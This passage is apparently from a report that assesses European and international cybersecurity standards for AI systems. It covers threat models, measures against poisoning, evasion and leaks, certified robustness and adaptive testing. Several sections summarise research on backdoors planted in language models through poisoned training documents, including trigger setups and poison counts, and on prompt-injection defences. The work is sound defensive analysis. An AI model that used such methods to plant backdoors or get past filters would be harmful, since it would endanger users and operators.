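The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is about 3% for three attempts and 63% for a hundred. The limit of three tries per badge therefore keeps the chance low for an intruder with one badge, but an intruder with 30 stolen badges has 90 tries and about a 60% chance. In practice, attempts are rarely independent. An attacker may learn from failures, which raises the chance of success, or repeat a trick that cannot work, in which case more attempts don't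 help.

A budget can also be too wide. If a standard required the email agent to withstand any message from an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited attempts, probably no provider could show that its agent complied, and customers could not tell a good agent from a bad one. Providers might also try to comply by making their systems useless. A gate that rejects every slightly unusual face will stop most masks, but it will also reject staff so often that they will soon prop the door open.

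Somebody has to decide where the budget lies between these extremes. Tamponi and colleagues, who write about robustness in general, argue that standards meant for every kind of AI system leave too much to providers' interpretation and risk arbitrary choices. They note that protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They propose general standards for shared principles, more specific standards for each field, and a repository where providers can propose new methods and share what they have learned.

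A standard could set a minimum attack budget for each type of system, which providers may exceed but not reduce. A fixed minimum would go out of date, and would sometimes make a provider test for an attack that its customers will never face. Still, it seems better than leaving the choice entirely to the provider, who saves money by assuming a weak attacker.

Principle 3, which allows alternative measures, makes this more important. Some allowance is necessary. Under principle 4, the aim is to reduce risks in line with the state of the art, which the CEN-CENELEC risk-management draft defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. A provider therefore has a fair argument against installing a defence that has worked only in a laboratory. Attackers, however, can use a new method the day it is published.

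The principle concerns techniques, so it gives the provider no reason to assume a weaker attacker. Suppose the email agent's provider can't train the model to ignore instructions hidden in messages. Asking the owner to confirm each file before the agent sends it could be a good substitute. But the provider should test the confirmation step against the same stranger, with the same knowledge and 100 emails, and include owners who click "yes" without reading. If the provider lowers the limit to ten emails because the confirmation step fails at 100, it has changed the threat model, and the documentation should record this as a risk the provider has accepted.

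## The measures a standard can require

After settling the threat model, the provider has to choose measures against the threats in it. Clause 10 of prEN 18282 covers this step, and DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) lists the clause's headings. Each item listed in Article 15(5) of the AI Act, from data poisoning to model flaws, has five sub-clauses: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The 25 sub-clauses take up about eleven pages, which leaves little room for engineering detail.

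Preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, and detecting it means noticing it. A provider responds by limiting the damage while the attack is under way, then resolves the problem by removing its cause. "Control" is the vaguest of the five words, but a sensible reading is that the provider keeps the remaining risk within the limit it has accepted.

### Preventing poisoning

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups the defences by stage: developers can remove suspicious data before training, reduce its influence during training, or look for its effects in the finished model. Prevention depends mostly on the first stage, when developers choose which data and ready-made components to use.

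A provenance record lists where each item came from and when the developer obtained it, so the developer can leave out sources it doesn't trust. But a respectable website may carry comments from anyone, so the developer may know the site without knowing who wrote the text.

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the string. If a company downloads a model and its hash matches the one the developer published, the company can be confident that nobody altered the file along the way. However, the hash would also match if the developer had unknowingly published a poisoned model. An attacker who controls the download page can also replace both the file and the hash, so the company should get the hash from a separate source.

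Filters remove unsuitable text before training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets past them. They inserted text into the comment sections of stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the kind of pipeline that developers use. Of the pages where the planted text survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. But only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the attack. If an attacker had tried every page in the crawl, about 0.13% of pages would have reached the training data with planted text, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large training set.

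Whether such a share is dangerous depends on how much poison an attack needs, which earlier research usually expressed as a percentage of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, challenged that approach in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

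This finding is a problem for any standard that limits unchecked training text by percentage. Suppose a standard allowed 0.1% of the text to come from unchecked sources. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the limit would allow about 155,000 poisoned documents, roughly 620 times as many as the attack needed. It would allow even more as training sets grew. A limit of 100 unchecked documents would be much stricter, but no developer that trains on the open web could meet it. That limit would not be safe in general either, because 100 is only the number at which one particular attack failed.

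Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the initial training data and followed it with three stages of clean training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. With the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), it still did so on 1.4% of prompts, although that figure comes from a single run. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the number and share of poisoned documents rose together,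 and the results can't show which of them mattered.

For a different attack, the share of poisoned examples clearly mattered. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing models on short answers that subtly favoured a particular person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, including a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked and a model that reworded every example. The attack was demanding, though, because in most tests they poisoned every training example. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) also found that a model's general quality fell as the proportion of corrupted text rose, but they did not measure backdoors.

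The evidence therefore gives a committee no safe threshold for poisoned documents, whether by number or by share. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, meaning they would have to catch almost every poisoned document. A filter that caught 99% of 25,000 planted documents would still miss 250. A standard has better grounds for requiring developers to record their sources and limit what a poisoned model could do.

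### Preventing evasion

The main way to make a model resist adversarial examples is to train it on them. Adversarial training solves this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and x is an input whose correct label is y. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. S is the set of changes that the attack budget allows, and E is the average over the training data. For each input, the developer searches for the change δ in S that makes the model most wrong. The developer then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, and repeats both steps many times. AESIA's guide to the AI Act suggests something simpler, which is to include known adversarial examples in the training set. This is cheaper but weaker, because the changes that fool the model will be different once its parameters have changed.

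RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, shows how well the method now works. One of its tests uses small photos in ten classes and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which a person might not notice. The top model on RobustBench labels 93.68% of the unaltered photos correctly, but only 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, reports that this model was still in first place. In a harder test with 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench scores 75.22% on unaltered photos and 42.66% under attack.

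These scores are also provisional. The second-placed model in the ten-class test would have ranked first with its score of 75.28% under AutoAttack, the ranking's usual set of four attacks, but an attack better suited to the model's design lowered its score to 73.10%.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing and data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* notes that finding a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the model, and it tested on only a quarter of the photos to save computing. The top model in the ten-class test needed 300 million synthetic images on top of the ordinary training set. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal inputs. The best ordinary models score above 99% on the same ten classes, so the top robust model makes several times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture and training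 data, and *VanillaBench* (2026) warns that comparisons across architectures can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Training against a set of changes S gives a provider no assurance about changes outside S, as the example of handwritten digits with altered backgrounds showed. Even within S, the search used in training may miss the worst change. In some cases, certified defences can provide a mathematical proof that covers every change in S. A standard that requires adversarial training should therefore make the provider state S and report accuracy with and without an attack.

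### Preventing leaks

An attacker who wants to copy a model or reconstruct its training data often needs a great many answers, so a provider can limit how many queries each account may send. If copying a model takes a million queries and the limit is 1,000 a day, one account would need nearly three years, but 100 accounts would need only ten days. AESIA recommends limits by user, device and internet address, which makes it harder to spread the work over many accounts. It also suggests rounding the system's answers or adding noise to them, so that each one reveals less. These measures help little when one answer is enough, as when a chatbot recites its hidden instructions.

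Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person's record. The developer adds random noise during training, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without that record. In its simplest form, a training method M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes R,

P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R)

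The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. At ε = 5, the limit is a factor of about 148. If a standard required "differential privacy" without a maximum ε, a provider could comply while giving almost no protection. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, so providers have a reason to choose a large one. AESIA's worked example, a system that decides on applications for public aid, uses differential privacy but states no ε.

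The method also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or its hidden instructions, and it gives little protection to a fact that appears in many people's records.

### Detecting attacks

A detector scores each input, training document or series of queries, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. AESIA suggests, for example, an alarm when an input looks unlike the data the system was built for, or when the model has low confidence in its answer. These are reasonable signs of an attack, but attacks on many systems are so rare that even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones.

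Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs. A million inputs would include 100 attacks, of which the detector would catch 95. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one in 106 alarms would be real. An employee who spent two minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms would need about 336 hours to review them all.

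A higher detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught every attack, only one alarm in 101 would be real. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, about half the alarms would be real. About half would also be real if the false-alarm rate stayed the same but attacks were a hundred times as common, so a detector that is useless for one company may suit another. A standard should therefore require providers to report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate and to state how common they expect attacks to be.

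Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, make a similar demand after studying filters that screen documents before a language model reads them. The filters scored nearly perfectly on published tests, but their scores depended on how the tests' creators had made the poisoned documents. When the researchers removed one telltale feature, the filters still ranked poisoned documents as more suspicious than clean ones, but their decisions at the chosen threshold failed. A provider could therefore honestly report an excellent ranking score for a filter that didn't work in its product.

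Backdoors are harder to detect because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after their initial training, against 58.3% for the clean one, so ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the problem. Draganov and colleagues had some success revealing hidden preferences by questioning finished models, but less when a trigger controlled the preference. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of the data and the trained model.

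### Responding

After an alarm or a customer complaint, the provider can slow down or block the sender, hold an action until someone has checked it, or take the system offline. If each input came from a different person, automatically and permanently blocking everyone flagged by the detector above would shut out about 105 innocent people for every attacker. A short delay or an extra check is a better response to a weak alarm. Blocking the user after an indirect prompt injection would punish the victim.

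After a poisoning attack, the provider may have nobody to block, because the attacker may have planted the documents years earlier. The provider can withdraw the model or return to an earlier version it trusts, if it has one. ETSI requires developers and operators to create and test plans for incident management and recovery, but only recommends that operators make sure they can restore "a known good state". A recovery plan is of little use without that ability. Operators may also struggle to tell which state is good, since every version saved after the poisoned data entered training could contain the backdoor.

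### Resolving

To remove poison from a model, the developer needs to find the documents responsible, delete them and retrain from a version that was not trained on them. Without provenance records, it may have to retrain from scratch. Either option could be very expensive for a large model, so companies will be tempted to keep training on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor in one of their smaller experiments, but the backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues survived extensive clean training. A provider that relies on further training should have to show that the backdoor has gone.

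Records of the training process also help here. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes a separate ETSI specification, TS 104 033, for the platforms on which companies train and run models. It covers resuming training after a cyberattack. It also covers a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained, which investigators could use to work out which versions came after the poisoned data.

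Evasion is harder to resolve because there is often no single fault to remove. The developer can retrain the model on the inputs that fooled it, but other inputs may still fool it. Some leaks can't be resolved at all, because information such as a patient's medical history can't be replaced the way a password can.

### Controlling what remains

Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent may do. The agent has to run a command before it causes this kind of harm, so the operator can give it only the permissions it needs, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm the risky ones. These limits work equally well whether the bad command came from poisoned training data, a planted email or an ordinary mistake.

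The same approach works for other attacks. A gate that requires a valid badge as well as a matching face limits what an intruder gains by fooling the camera. The simplest control for confidentiality is to leave out of the training data any personal information the system doesn't need.

Controls tend to weaken over time because staff add permissions for new tasks and rarely remove old ones. AESIA recommends a dashboard with thresholds for accuracy and robustness, so that operators can see when a system's behaviour changes. Such a dashboard will catch a gradual decline more easily than a single well-aimed attack.

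### Broad duties and checkable ones

Some of these measures are much easier to check than others, as the design and development provisions of EN 304 223 show. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that the design and implementation of their AI systems allow them "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI does not specify an attacker, an attack budget or an acceptable success rate, so two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a product conforms. Hardly any system would meet a literal reading of the provision, given how many defences researchers have broken, but a provider could meet a loose reading by showing that it had thought about security.

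| Provision | Duty | What an auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Systems "shall" withstand adversarial attacks | Design documents and the provider's own threat analysis | Which attacks count, and how often they may succeed |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers "shall" release hashes for the model components they share | Whether the hashes match the files | Whether the components were safe to begin with |
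| 5.2.4-2.1 | Records of training data "should" include the source, and the date and time of collection | A sample of the records, if they exist | Whether to keep such records at all |
| 5.2.2-2 | Developers who offer an API (a connection for other software) "shall" apply controls against attacks through it | Whether the controls exist and work as described | How strict the controls must be |
| 5.1.2-6 | Permissions on other systems "shall" go no further than the system's functions require | Each permission against the function it serves | How broadly the provider may define a function |

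ETSI should require developers to record the address of each public web page they train on and the time they collected it. Under provision 5.2.4-2, developers must document where they got public training data, but recording these details is only a recommendation. A developer might write "pages from the public web" and claim to have met the requirement. If someone later reported that a website had been poisoned in March, the developer couldn't tell whether it had trained on the poisoned pages. ETSI itself expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so they will need a record to check. Because web pages change, developers should also keep a copy or a hash of the text.

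ETSI could answer that auditors should read the broad duty together with the others. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires a threat analysis, and an auditor could ask whether the system withstands the threats listed there. But ETSI only recommends that threat modelling cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. It also lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. If a provider listed few threats and had a high risk tolerance, its system would not have to withstand much. ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, may narrow the range of possible verdicts, but the requirement itself does not.

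A better argument for broad duties is that prescribed techniques go out of date. AESIA's guide, revised in December 2025, lists several defences against evasion, including defensive distillation and random changes to inputs. It cites an old NIST draft for the state of the art, although NIST had published its full taxonomy nine months earlier. ETSI's list of references, also from December 2025, still gives the 2023 edition of that taxonomy. If lists of defences like AESIA's were binding, companies would have to keep installing defences that researchers had already broken, and auditors would have to approve them.

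This is a good reason not to prescribe particular defences, but it hardly applies to hashes, source records or limits on permissions, which don't depend on any one attack and should stay useful for years. However, having these measures in place shows little about whether the system resists attack. The laboratory's gate could meet every checkable duty in the table and still open for a man in a rubber mask, so a standard also needs a duty about outcomes.

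That duty could be much more precise than 5.1.2-2. It could require the provider to set a maximum success rate for attacks, given the attacker and attack budget in the threat model, and to show through testing that attacks do not exceed it. Particular techniques could then go in an annex of examples, which the committee could update without changing the duty. A provider could drop a technique once researchers had broken it, and would have to replace it if attacks began to succeed more often than the limit allows. DIN's contents list shows that prEN 18282 has such a section, "Examples of measures", in a non-binding annex.

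## What can be proved about robustness

For some defences against evasion, a provider can offer not only test results but also a mathematical proof that no input change within a stated limit will alter the output. Researchers call this guarantee certified robustness. A standard could require such proofs wherever they are available, but so far they exist mainly for image classifiers and cover only small changes.

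### Randomised smoothing

A widely used method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee. It works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise on every value in the image comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
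2. Let an ordinary classifier label each noisy copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Use the vote shares to calculate how far an attacker could change the image without changing the answer.

The last step gives the certified radius R:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability that it gets any particular other label. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of an attacker's change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value in the image. If this size is less than R, the answer stays the same.

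The proof works because an attacker who changes the image shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the range of likely copies stays mostly the same, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that would still fit the observed vote. With two labels, a change of size d leaves the winner with at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the vote.

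Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If there are only two labels, a change of size 0.5 could at worst cut the top label's share from 90% to about 61%, and a change of 0.64 could cut it to 50%.

This is a very small change. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over all of them, each value moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.4 of one brightness level in 255. If the attacker instead spreads it evenly over a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, each value still moves by less than two levels. A printed sticker would normally change the values far more than that, and so would the rubber mask at the laboratory's gate.

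Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds per photo on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. A gate could therefore use the voting classifier in daily operation, but its provider would probably calculate certificates only for a set of test photos.

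The classifier also abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker can force it to abstain with a change slightly smaller than R. Someone who could tamper with the gate's camera images could therefore lock out the staff, even though the certificate might keep an intruder from getting in.

### Proofs from inside the network

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of how the classifier works. Other methods use the network's parameters and can give a guarantee with no chance of error.

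Bound propagation starts with the range of values each input could take under attack, then calculates the range of possible results at every layer. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − 3y + 1 must lie between 0.9 and 1.9. If the lowest possible final score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no attack within the limit can succeed.

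The ranges usually become too wide as the program works through the network. If two parts of a network both calculate x and a later layer subtracts one result from the other, the answer is always 0. But if x is between 0 and 1, a program that tracks only ranges would put the answer between −1 and 1. The program may therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Exact methods avoid this problem, but exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

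Developers can instead build a network so that each layer limits how much it amplifies a change. The maximum amplification of the whole network is its Lipschitz constant, L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2, using the same measure of distance as above. If L is 1 and the winning label leads by 1, no change smaller than about 0.71 can alter the answer. The calculation needs only one pass through the network, so a gate could produce a certificate for every face it scans.

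This requires special training, because the known bound on L for an ordinary network is usually so large that the certificate is useless. It also doesn't work for standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, because their attention layers, which relate each part of an input to the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

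### How much the certificates cover

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model both labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly within the limit. It can't be higher than the model's accuracy under any real attack within the same limit. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
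|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

To certify larger changes, a provider has to add more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. At a radius of 3.0, the classifier got more than half the photos wrong even without an attack.

Later methods have improved on these figures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026) quotes 45% at a radius of 1.0 and 28% at 2.0 for a method from 2020. Its own method beat every earlier one in its ImageNet comparison except those that use diffusion models (image generators that can remove noise), which were about 9 to 12 times slower. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant and one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had no more than 32 million. They report that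 these networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over previous Lipschitz models at a radius of 1.0.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figure, a certified accuracy of 86.1% on the small photos in ten classes that RobustBench also uses. This figure needs careful comparison because it uses a different limit, under which the changes to all the values may add up to no more than 0.5. That is enough to move one value by about 127 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.04 of a level each. When the limit rose to 3.0, the method's certified accuracy fell only to 81.0%, while the best earlier method in the comparison fell from 69.8% to 29.2%. The new method speeds up the calculation by replacing the network with a simplified local approximation, so an auditor should ask for a proof that the certificate holds for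 the real network before accepting it.

Work on bound propagation and related methods still uses fairly small networks. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses seven-layer networks. It allows changes of up to 8 levels per value on the ten-class photos, but only 1 level on a harder set with more classes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for the ten-class photos at 8 levels.

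A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is right. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an image will stay wrong about every image within the radius. If the gate mistakes an intruder in a mask for an employee, a certificate for that image would guarantee that it still accepts him after a slight change to the mask. The lack of a certificate doesn't show that a model is weak either, since a model may resist attacks that nobody can prove it resists. A standard that demanded certificates from every image classifier could therefore push providers towards models that are less accurate or easier to fool with stickers.

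Standards would do better to accept a certificate as evidence for the part of the attack budget it covers and require tests for the rest. The provider should state the radius, the distance measure, the certified accuracy, the accuracy without an attack and any chance that the certificate is wrong. It should also show that customers receive the system it certified. With randomised smoothing, for example, there is no guarantee if the provider ships the original classifier without the noise and voting.

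### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover both proofs and tests in ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report published in March 2021, is an overview of existing methods (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2, on formal methods (mathematical proof), has been an International Standard since August 2023. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft that ISO/IEC still listed as under development in mid-2026, after voting on it closed in April.

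In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) describe a process in which the developer models the network mathematically, states the requirement as a mathematical property and applies a formal method to check it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A standard that relies on Part 2 should state that an inconclusive result doesn't count as a pass.

Under Part 2, the developer must define the network's domain, meaning its set of possible inputs, using clear attributes such as the size of a face in a photo. Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, so a provider can't cite it as evidence that its product reached a particular level of robustness.

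ISO/IEC also distinguish local properties from global ones. A local property might be that a network still recognises a particular photo of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers only that photo, so proofs for 10,000 test photos don't guarantee anything about the next one. A global property covers every possible input. Global properties are easier to state when each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, than when the inputs are millions of pixels.

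Part 3 is closer to ordinary testing. The December 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires developers to set and justify a threshold before the assessment, such as allowing at most 2% of test cases to fail. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect new data and check it against the same threshold. These requirements are useful because they make it harder for developers to choose a threshold after seeing the results, although developers still decide what the threshold is.

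The draft acknowledges that its methods for estimating the probability of failure are "not sound", so they can miss a failure that exists. It also says little about attackers. Its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness says that developers "can" measure the error rate under a fixed maximum change, and names some methods for creating the changes. "Can" expresses a possibility, not a requirement, and the clause doesn't mention adaptive attacks. Many of the draft's other examples involve random faults, such as noise, bad lighting or typing errors, rather than deliberate attacks.

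### Why the proofs don't carry over to language

For images, researchers can use a small numerical distance as a rough substitute for "the same picture", but text has no good equivalent. "Send the file to Anna" and "Don't send the file to Anna" differ by one word, while "Anna needs that document, please forward it" makes the first request in mostly different words. A proof that covers only a few changed words misses the paraphrase, and one that covers enough changes to include the paraphrase also includes the opposite instruction, to which the model should respond differently.

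A provider could prove something narrower. Suppose a filter checks messages of 20 words, each word has five approved synonyms, and the attacker may replace up to three words. Each message then has 147,350 altered versions, and a computer could check them all. The proof would not cover an attacker who writes a new message, switches languages or spreads the request over several messages. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 notes that the number of valid English sentences is infinite, although a developer can limit their length.

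Chatbot outputs also make proofs difficult. For a classifier, the property to prove is that the label stays the same. A chatbot may give many acceptable answers to one question, so a provider would want to prove that none of its answers is harmful, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmful" that a verifier could use. Proofs about the software around a model, such as a proof that an agent can't send files to unapproved addresses, avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the model interprets its input.

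### NIST's argument from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that for any policy on what users may ask a language model, some adversarial prompts will get around it. In the proof, Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, extends the reasoning of the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. According to the headline of NIST's announcement on 9 June 2026, the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems (NIST, 2026).

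Vassilev first assumes a system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, because a user can always lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true for infinitely many blocked prompts. If the checker could confirm it for one of them, a short program could search through all the prompts and proofs, find such a prompt and output it. Storing n in the program takes few bits, about 20 when n is a million. For a large enough n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits and would output a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output.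 This is a contradiction, so for such n the checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev's conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from the theorem he proves. The unprovable statement concerns the length of a program, not whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a filter, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. A filter that blocked everything would be useless, but no adversarial prompt would get through, even though its checker still couldn't prove those statements about program length.

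A second theorem deals with real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. Nobody could write it, since there are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages using only 26 letters and a space, but that is a practical obstacle rather than the kind of limit Gödel discovered. The proof also has a gap, because the statement about program length is false in one of its two cases, and a checker is working correctly when it declines to confirm it.

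*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a more direct argument about guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a given program. It shows that for certain kinds of danger, no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. A cautious guardrail that allowed only 50 programs known to be safe would block every dangerous program, but it would also block a great many harmless ones.

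None of these results gives a failure rate or accounts for an attacker's budget. A filter that fails on one attempt in ten and a filter that fails on one in ten billion both fit Vassilev's conclusion, because some prompt gets past each of them. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails would almost certainly beat the first filter and would have about a one in 100 million chance against the second.

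Vassilev acknowledges that his proofs give attackers no method for finding a successful prompt. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new successful prompts and update their policies to cover them. This is good advice, but the record of broken defences supports it better than his theorems do. He also argues, more simply, that a finite set of rules will struggle with the endless ambiguity of human language, which is plausible without any appeal to Gödel.

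## Testing and the pass mark

A certificate covers only small changes to an input, so a provider has to test its system against everything else in the attack budget. Failed attacks are good evidence only if the tester who designed them was competent, knew how the defence worked and made a serious effort.

### Testing by someone who knows the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, explains how to run such a test. It is mainly about image classifiers, but most of its advice also applies to language models.

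The tester starts with a precise claim. The provider of the laboratory's gate might claim that an intruder with a stolen badge, who has three tries and can wear or hold anything, gets in less than 1% of the time. If the tester gets in by unplugging the camera, she hasn't disproved the claim, but she should report the problem because it may mean the claim isn't worth much. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also starts with this step. It recommends that developers turn a policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must meet, and specify which attackers they have in mind.

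The provider then tells the tester how the defence works. A real intruder may know less but might have years to find out, while the tester may have two weeks. Access to the code also saves work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked defences in 2018, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. Carlini and colleagues let a provider keep a secret from the tester only if the provider can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it. That allows random noise that the gate draws afresh for each photo, but not a password in a chatbot's hidden instructions.

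Next, the tester works out why the defence might fail and designs attacks to exploit those weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues studied each defence's paper and source code for possible weaknesses, tried an attack, and revised it using what they learned. Running a published attack with its default settings isn't enough, because its inventors tuned it against older defences.

Testing only with attacks that the developer used in training isn't enough either, and this can happen by accident. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developer Reflection trained its model partly on prompt-injection tasks from Gray Swan, a company that also runs public attack competitions. Those tasks are a sensible source of training data, but if the model later did well in a Gray Swan test, some of its success could come from familiarity with similar tasks. Providers should disclose such overlaps.

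When an attack fails, the tester has to check that the attack itself works. Suppose she uses software that alters the camera's image. If she lets it change every pixel by any amount, it could replace the intruder's face with the employee's, so it should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the software is faulty. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the software was stopping too early. For an email agent, she can check the attack by running it on a copy without the defence. She should check successes too, as Nasr and colleagues did by hand, to make sure that the scoring program hadn't counted failed attacks as successes.

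The tester then varies the effort, for example by allowing larger changes or more attempts. Carlini and colleagues recommend graphing the attack's success rate against effort, up to the point where the attack always succeeds. The graph lets a customer see whether the defence weakens gradually or fails suddenly just beyond the limit the provider chose.

Finally, she reports the worst case for each input. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on photos 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on photos 21 to 50. Each attack succeeds 30% of the time, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 50 photos. The accuracy to report is

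average over x of [ min over a ∈ A of f(a(x)) ]

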